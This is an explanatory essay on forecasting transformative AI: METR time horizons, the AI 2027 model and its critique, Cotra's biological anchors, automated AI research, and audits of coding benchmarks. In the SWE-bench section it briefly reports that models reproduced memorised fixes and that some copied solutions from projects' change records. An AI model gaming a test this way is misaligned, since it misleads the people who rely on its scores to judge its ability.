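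Kwa and colleagues chose a lower target, a month of work (167 hours), partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, but the date could be as early as 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. They said the interval left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether results on their tasks would carry over to ordinary work.

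An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes these dates surprisingly little. If all of METR's horizons were ten times too long, the forecaster would need 3.3 more doublings, which would add 10 months at the fastest rate in the table and 23 months at the slowest. The same reasoning applies to comparing AI with experienced employees, because the workers METR timed were new to the code they worked on. On some real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. Measured against the maintainers, a model's horizon would be shorter by about the same factor, or roughly two to four doublings.

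An error in only the newest measurements shifts the forecast more, because it also changes the slope. Suppose the horizon seems to have doubled eight times in two years, or once every 91 days. At that rate, seven more doublings would take 21 months. If the latest horizon is really half as long, there were only seven doublings in those two years, or one every 104 days, and the forecaster now needs eight more, which would take 27 months.

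Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how such errors grow with distance in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They studied the costs of 53 technologies and treated each as an exponential trend that a random shock pushes up or down every year. If the shocks are independent and the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* years of data, the typical error *τ* years ahead is

*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

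where *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second is there because past shocks have distorted the estimate of the trend itself, and this error grows faster the further ahead the forecaster looks. Farmer and Lafond tested their approach by making forecasts from earlier years in their own data. The errors were of about the expected size once they allowed for shocks in neighbouring years to resemble each other, which makes long forecasts worse.

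If a typical yearly shock to the AI trend is worth one doubling, a forecast based on seven years of data has a typical error of 1.1 doublings one year ahead and 2.5 doublings four years ahead. With two years of data, the typical errors are 1.2 and 3.5 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of 3.5 doublings shifts the forecast date by about 14 months in either direction. The trend since 2024 may be closer to the current rate than the trend since 2019 is, but a forecaster who uses the shorter trend should give a wider range of dates.

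The formula also assumes that the underlying rate never changes. The rate could fall if cheap computing power runs out, or rise if AI speeds up AI research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the company's use of AI. A forecaster who expects the acceleration to continue needs a formula in which the rate increases over time.

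### The curve behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* used such a curve. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025, along with a quantitative model. The model estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. That milestone is narrower than transformative AI, which follows soon after it in the scenario.

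The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes, doubling it every 4.5 months until it reaches the length that a superhuman coder would need. The two main forecasters disagreed about that length. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work (about 250 hours, or 1,000 times the starting value), and Eli Lifland chose ten years (about 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times).

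They divided most of the probability between two curves. One was a plain exponential. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time *T* and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the doublings take *T*, *T*(1 − α), *T*(1 − α)² and so on. The first *n* doublings together take

*T* × (1 − (1 − α)^*n*) / α.

As *n* grows, (1 − α)^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds *T*/α. If *T* is 4.5 months and α is 0.1, that limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit within this finite time, as in Roodman's model of economic growth, so the horizon becomes infinite. The table gives the months needed for different values of α.

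| Reduction per doubling (α) | 1,000-fold growth | 80,000-fold growth | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain exponential) | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% (used in the model) | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's stricter requirement for a superhuman coder delays its forecast arrival by 28 months compared with Jurkovic's if the trend is a plain exponential, but by only 8 months if the trend accelerates. With an accelerating trend, even a large disagreement about what a superhuman coder must be able to do has little effect on the forecast.

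The starting value loses its importance in the same way. Suppose the best AI of 2025 had an 80% horizon of 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes. The horizon would still reach 250 hours in just under 45 months on the accelerating curve, compared with 17 years on the exponential. Since making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter barely changes the accelerating forecast, that forecast depends almost entirely on *T* and α and very little on METR's measurement of today's AI.

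### The critique and the reply

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. Titotal pointed out that the forecasters had given α no uncertainty, although few other numbers in the model mattered as much. The caption of a graph on the *AI 2027* website gave the speedup as 15% per doubling, while the simulations used 10%. The graph also did not come from the model. Lifland confirmed that he and his colleagues had meant it only to give a rough idea, but members of the project had since plotted new AI systems on it and presented the match as weak evidence for their forecast.

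The critique then considered what would justify a curve of this shape. For models released up to March 2025, METR had found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a finite date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because its early part looks just like an exponential, so the data cannot show where it will level off.

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's points to show how little could be concluded from the data. Both curves had three adjustable parameters and fit about equally well. The horizon became infinite by 2030 on one, which was the *AI 2027* curve with slightly different parameter values, but was a few months in 2030 on the other. titotal thought METR had been right not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential to only 11 data points.

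The forecasters had offered some reasons to expect acceleration, and titotal disputed each of them:

- AI companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them. But if so, later models look further ahead of earlier ones than they really are, and the true trend is slower. The forecasters agreed to drop this argument.
- For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. But language models learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of projects that last months.
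- Horizons had grown faster since 2024. But a single change, such as new training methods for long tasks, could have moved progress onto a faster exponential without making every later doubling shorter.

The project's preferred, more complicated method began by estimating when AI would outperform the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming it would level off well above the best human result. If they had assumed a ceiling just below that result, the curve would never have reached it. But titotal found that the simulations used dates each forecaster had chosen by judgement, which differed considerably from the dates on the fitted curve.

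In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, that their original case for acceleration was underdeveloped, and that they had joined the parts of the second method badly. They also conceded a bug in the part of the model that speeds up progress as AI takes over more of the research. When titotal ran this part backwards, it made progress in 2022 implausibly slow. Correcting the bug made the median date for a superhuman coder about 9 months later.

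The forecasters paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After the corrections the two had prompted and a few smaller ones of the forecasters' own, Lifland's median under the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The corrections roughly doubled the time between the model's publication and the median, from 28 months to 55.

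The forecasters kept the accelerating curve. Lifland had given it a weight of 45% and now thought he should have given it more. His main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no longest task, so its horizon would by definition be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI will ever exist, growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

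Whether that follows depends on how one scores success. METR counts the share of attempts that succeed. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so even an AI that beat them at every length might succeed less than 80% of the time on tasks that take a hundred years. The original write-up mentioned this problem, and titotal later discussed it. Lifland replied that he meant a horizon relative to people, under which an AI only has to do what people can do, at a comparable speed and cost. The argument works under that definition, but METR did not measure its past horizons in quite that way. And even if growth must eventually become faster than exponential, it could remain exponential until the horizon is several years long, so the argument is no reason to think that each doubling in 2025 already took 10% less time than the one before.

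Lifland's second argument bears more directly on the next few years. He thinks long tasks resemble each other more than short ones do. A one-year task and a two-year task both require planning, noticing mistakes and keeping track of a project, so an AI that can do the first should soon be able to do the second. Research on METR's tasks gives this some support. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI and compared this with how long it takes people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

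A similar flat stretch among tasks that take several months would produce the rapid doublings that Lifland expects, while a steep stretch would produce a slowdown. Which is more likely cannot be judged from METR's 228 tasks, because none of them takes longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but leading models passed through the flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of that growth required less improvement in AI than the chart suggests.

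The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone should use a model like this. titotal declined to offer another forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied that people have to rely on some view of the future, for example when deciding whether to spend years at law school. They argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and they regarded large corrections as normal in a young field. Publishing the code let strangers find the mistakes, which would have been impossible with an intuitive forecast. But many readers had seen the 2027 date before the corrections moved it by more than two years.

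New measurements will distinguish the two curves only slowly. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, the exponential gives an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours after one year, and the accelerating curve gives 1.9 hours. METR's standard method put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 70 minutes in early 2026, and reasonable alternatives put it up to twice as high, so both curves were still possible. The exponential gives 10 hours after two years and 64 hours after three, while the accelerating curve gives 38 hours and almost 10,000 hours. If METR has enough long tasks by April 2027, it should be able to tell 10 hours from 38. But a plain exponential with a doubling time of 3.3 months would also reach 38 hours by then, so a forecaster would need several more measurements to know whether the doubling time is still getting shorter.

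## Estimating dates from compute and automated research

A time-horizon curve shows how fast AI has improved but not why. Other forecasters start from the causes, which are computing power, money, better algorithms and, more recently, AI systems that help with the research. They estimate how much of these inputs transformative AI will need, project how fast they will grow, and work out when there will be enough.

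### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is the best-known forecast of this kind. She used the human brain as a guide because no other known system has general intelligence.

The calculation starts with how much computation the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, multiplied the number of synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) by how often each receives a signal (0.1 to 1 times a second) and by the operations needed to reproduce one signal's effect (1 to 100 FLOP). This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and he thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. Cotra assumed that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution and used 10¹⁶ for a transformative system.

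That is the compute needed to run the system. Training takes far more, because the system must learn from a huge number of examples, and nobody knew how many. Cotra therefore spread her probability over six reference points, called anchors, and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

| Anchor | Guide to the cost of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
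| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

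The lifetime anchor gives the lowest estimate, 10²⁴ FLOP, which is what a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor gives the highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. For the three horizon anchors, training compute is the computation per second times the length of each example times the number of examples. ("Horizon" here means the wait for feedback during training, not METR's time horizon.) Suppose, for illustration, that the network needs 10¹⁴ examples. Training then takes about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP if each example lasts 30 seconds, 4 × 10³⁴ if it lasts ten hours, and 3 × 10³⁷ if it lasts a year. Cotra's overall median was roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, about a trillion times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

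She then projected how much training computation a developer could afford in each future year. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the largest economy. The forecast for each year is the share of the weighted anchors below the affordable amount. That share passed 50% in the early 2050s.

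*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median around 2040. Progress had been surprisingly fast, and Cotra had come to think that training with quick feedback might be enough. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, so part of the ten-year shift comes from forecasting an easier event. She attributed most of these changes to further thought and conversation, and much less to events in the world.

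### Whether the brain is a useful guide

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to how much a program needs. Depending on its algorithm, a program might need far less than the brain or fail with any amount. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had estimated the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and expected machines with human-level intelligence by about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow.

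Developers have also passed Cotra's lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, without building transformative AI. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, 20 times that anchor's figure. But Cotra had given the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that he used the model to bound the date, not to pinpoint it. If wasteful methods that people already understand would produce transformative AI once computing is cheap enough, a better algorithm can only make it arrive sooner. On this reading, Yudkowsky's view that researchers would find something better is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner than the model's estimate.

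Such a bound holds only if the wasteful methods would work and the estimate includes all the compute they need. The forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* asked whether Cotra's highest anchor leaves out the compute needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolve. One reply was that shortcuts might let such a simulation run on a millionth of the compute, and that developers would never come close to using as much compute as this anchor assumes anyway. The second point may be true if a lower anchor is right, but then the evolution anchor does not support the bound.

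*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes Yudkowsky's side and explains when rough estimates work. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 4.6. But a single guess with no connection to the truth makes the product uninformative. The post treats the evolution anchor as a warning sign because more than 90% of its computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little to do with how humans became intelligent. Averaging such an anchor with others makes the forecast look cautious but helps only if the method that produced the anchors was sound.

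This is a fair criticism of the anchors, but the growth rates turned out to matter more.

### Which number was wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared Cotra's assumptions and those of a later model by Davidson with data from the research group Epoch AI. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computing. But they expected effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which became about 200% more efficient each year, compared with the roughly 30% Cotra had assumed.

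Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because researchers can improve faster on a simple, fixed test than on a goal nobody has reached. Alexander thinks she should have adjusted in the other direction, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the big savings, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room for improvement. Even the 16-month figure would have been too slow, since a 200% yearly gain halves the computation needed in under eight months. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any of the other three.

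A simplified calculation shows how much each input matters. It assumes constant growth rates from 2020 and gives the date when effective compute will have grown a trillionfold.

| Physical computing, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 22 | 2042 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 18 | 2038 |
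| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 3-fold (actual) | 13 | 2033 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 3-fold (actual) | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the efficiency figure alone moves the date by nine years. Making the training requirement a thousand times larger, which is the step from one horizon anchor to the next, delays it by about five years at the forecast rates and three at the actual ones. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's fuller model, the model's date for AGI became 2030. Cotra's median was later than the table's first row partly because she expected growth to slow once spending became very large. That could still happen, since no company can keep multiplying its spending indefinitely.

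In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relayed a different explanation from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who pointed to Cotra's guess that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude (some 300 times) worse than the brain. An error of one order of magnitude in a starting value like this moves the date by one or two years, so the error would have to be enormous to explain a 20-year gap.

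Alexander calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late, but he was comparing it with newer forecasts, because AGI had not arrived when he wrote. Only the inputs to her forecast have really been tested. The results support her assumption that progress would follow effective compute fairly smoothly, and they show that she was overconfident. She had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research had identified a cause in an earlier review. Cotra had used single values for efficiency growth and price declines, and using ranges would have spread her forecast over more years.

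### When AI does the research

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a steady rate. But if AI systems take over the work of improving them, each improvement allows more or better AI systems to work on the next one. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency also doubles the rate of research. To double efficiency again, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and the AI researchers now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

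2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, this is 0.71, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first. (In reality, efficiency would reach some physical limit.) If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last and progress slows down. So the loop accelerates without new hardware only if doubling the research more than doubles the efficiency.

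Nobody has measured *r* well enough to know whether it is above or below 1. By Epoch's figure, efficiency triples in a year. If total research doubled in that year, *r* is about 1.6. If it quadrupled, *r* is about 0.8. Measured growth in research depends on whether we count researchers, hours of work, or the computing power used for experiments. Efficiency is hard to measure too, since the rate of improvement on easy and hard tasks can differ tenfold. Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments. If experiments limit progress, doubling the number of automated researchers less than doubles the research, and *r* must be higher for the loop to keep going.

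Moorhouse's estimate of perhaps a 40% chance of an explosion driven by software alone was a judgement about questions like these. His paper with MacAskill also includes an argument that doesn't require the loop to sustain itself. They estimated that AI's cognitive labour grows about 25-fold a year, or 2,400%, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Their ratio of 500 comes from comparing these two growth rates.

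Fodor objected that MacAskill and Moorhouse adjusted only the AI side for better tools. Fodor is right that this makes the comparison uneven, but correcting it hardly changes the result. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do today. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rates, it would catch up in about 17 months. If better tools also made each human researcher 30% more productive every year, it would take 19 months, or 22 if they doubled human productivity every year.

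The units are a bigger problem, because a 25-fold increase in AI labour means 25 times as much of the work AI can already do. If AI cannot choose promising experiments or notice wrong results, 25 times as many copies won't be able to either, and people remain the bottleneck. Forecasters also risk counting AI's contribution twice, because much of what now makes human researchers more productive is AI. They need to know how much AI speeds up research, and in 2026 the companies began to publish figures on this.

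### Measurements from inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work led by AI is also a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35% faster.

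In the same month OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. People still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. Kirgis and colleagues had tested AI agents on less well-defined work that July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by giving them the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that AI's share of the engineering can rise much faster than its share of the judgement.

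The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined scores for unreleased models. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

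Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration is measurement error.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's progress had only doubled. Either people overestimate how much AI helps them, or most of the time they save goes into work that does little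 to speed up the company's progress.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that removing the evidence made METR's work harder to check, but feared that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

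Anthropic's own public figures had been even less informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. A forecaster who read only the public version could reasonably have assumed a much lower figure.

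### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, released a new model in December 2025 centred on the feedback loop. The model uses the level of effective compute to estimate how much of the coding AI can do and how well AI can choose which experiments to run (its "research taste"). Both speed up research, which raises effective compute, and the calculation repeats.

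The model has three main milestones. An "automated coder" exists when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is the closest of the three to AGI.

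The AI Futures Project first estimated when an automated coder would arrive by extending METR's time horizons. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that date from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the team preferred another method, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains with three numbers: how much AI speeds up coding now, how fast that gain is growing, and how large it would be with an automated coder. The gain is the speed-up minus 1, so a twofold speed-up is a gain of 1 and a twentyfold speed-up is a gain of 19. The first row below uses Kokotajlo's estimates, and each of the other rows changes one number to another value that the update discusses.

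| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Speed-up with an automated coder | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | May 2030 |

The most uncertain input is how large the speed-up from AI is today. Kokotajlo treated a factor of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. The study probably underestimated the benefit because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported a fourfold speed-up in April, but he suspected they were overestimating.

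The team also tried a third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and used the same projection of effective compute. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

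METR's assessment of Anthropic led the forecasters to revise these forecasts within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was now making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. Kokotajlo had also estimated a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters expected one in 2027, and their probabilities for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

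Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The team also kept only the model's simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of these, a superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. The date was later when they kept only those that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because the speed-up grew more slowly in these simulations than in most of the original selection.

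Keeping only the matching simulations assumes that the model is sound and that events are following one of its less likely paths. But such an unlikely result is also evidence that the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of the model, under which the result had a 4% chance, and thought the result had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing the result, the forecaster should be only about 35% sure of the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also relied on METR's central figures. If they had used the 1.4 that METR got from all developers, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would have been about 1.3.

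Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the forecasters were right to shorten their timelines but had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he estimated the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought much of the change was overdue, since the companies had been describing this acceleration for months.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings and then came to doubt the conclusions others had drawn from them. He considers growth in the computing power used for experiments a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute. If he is right, part of the acceleration depends on buying chips and will not be self-reinforcing.

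Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. The AI Futures Model treats this step as requiring more of the same research. People with long timelines usually doubt that, because an AI company can run millions of experiments on its own software but cannot collect data on medicine, law or management as easily. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks inside one AI company, so its result should hardly change the mind of someone who expects AI to stall outside such tasks.

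## Checking test scores against real work

People already use AI systems at work, so forecasters can partly check whether AI stalls outside well-specified tasks by comparing a system's test scores with what it adds to somebody's job. This comparison affects every date based on a trend in scores. Suppose a forecaster extends a trend in coding scores and concludes that AI will handle ordinary software projects by 2028. The forecaster is assuming that each extra point on the test adds roughly as much ability on ordinary projects as the last one did. That assumption fails if models have seen the test items in training, if the items are faulty, if developers optimise their models for the test, or if the test leaves out what makes real work hard.

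### The audits of SWE-bench

From August 2024 until early 2026, AI companies routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public Python projects. In each problem, a user had reported a fault and a programmer had fixed it. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

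OpenAI had assembled SWE-bench Verified, and in February 2026 it told developers to stop using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required details that the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Others checked for work that the report hadn't requested. For example, a report about one bug in a mathematics library came with tests for two more, which the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

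Faults like these lower scores, while contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, raises them. AI companies train on public code, and the SWE-bench projects are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check for contamination. All three could reproduce an original fix or details of a problem's description, and Google's model needed only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed knowledge of the release notes describing the change.

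The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the problems could score no more than about 84%. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. The 31 nearly impossible problems are worth 6.2 points, enough on their own to account for a rise of that size. A forecaster could not tell from the scores alone whether models had become better at repairing software or had remembered more of the answers.

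OpenAI recommended a newer test with longer tasks, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026 OpenAI audited that test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

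If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task scores 70%. To reach 80.3%, it must also pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and others require the model to guess or already know a hidden requirement. So at least ten of the 80 points are poor evidence of programming ability, and nobody knows how many of the 57 points gained in eight months are too.

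Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. A forecaster who wants a ten-year trend therefore has to combine several tests, each with its own faults.

### Fodor's general argument and Moorhouse's reply

A year before the first audit, Fodor (2025) argued in *Line Goes Up?* that benchmarks in general have problems of this kind. He compared them to intelligence tests, where practising the questions raises people's scores but makes those scores worse at predicting how they will do on anything else. Developers can fit a language model to a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can coach a person, even if the model has never seen any of the test's items, because they choose its training data and design and can keep whichever version scores best. In one experiment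 Fodor cites, training models on the practice portions of several tests doubled their scores on those tests and in some cases lowered their scores on others.

He also complained that test-makers seldom check whether systems with high scores also do well on tasks of practical importance. They tend to assume that a task that requires intelligence in a person will also measure intelligence in a machine. Chess showed long ago that this assumption can be badly wrong, since a program can beat any human player and be unable to do anything else a chess player does.

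Much of Fodor's evidence concerns how models' scores change when researchers alter the questions. GPT-4 answered 65% of a set of public physics questions correctly but only 26% of freshly generated ones. On school arithmetic problems, changing the names and numbers lowered models' scores by 1 to 9 percentage points. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered them by up to 65 points. The drop was 17 points for o1-preview, one of the newest models he discussed, which suggests that the weakness was already shrinking.

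The SWE-bench audits support Fodor's general point about what scores can establish. But he worried mainly that benchmarks overstate AI ability, whereas many of the faulty items made models look worse than they were. Faulty items can therefore mislead both a sceptic who takes failure on the last 20% of a test as proof of a lasting limitation and an enthusiast who takes success on the first 80% as proof of ability.

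Moorhouse replies that the best models would still do well on most of a long and varied list of tasks, and this reply has some force. Contamination can explain a high score on one public test, but it is a much poorer explanation for success on a varied, unpublished list, so that success should count as stronger evidence of real ability.

He had in mind skills such as memorisation, reading comprehension, abstract reasoning and general knowledge, each of which a tester can examine with short, self-contained questions. A model might answer nearly all of these questions and still fail at a three-week job with vague instructions, an impatient client and a colleague who has to approve the result. Testing a broad range of skills is a good answer to the suspicion that models have memorised the test, but it doesn't show how much harder the work is than the questions.

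### When a person has to accept the result

One way to measure that difference is to have people judge work that has passed an automated test. For a March report, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems. Nearly all of these had passed the automated tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers did not know which fixes came from AI.

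The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that pass the automated tests. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not repair the fault.

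METR does not regard this as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

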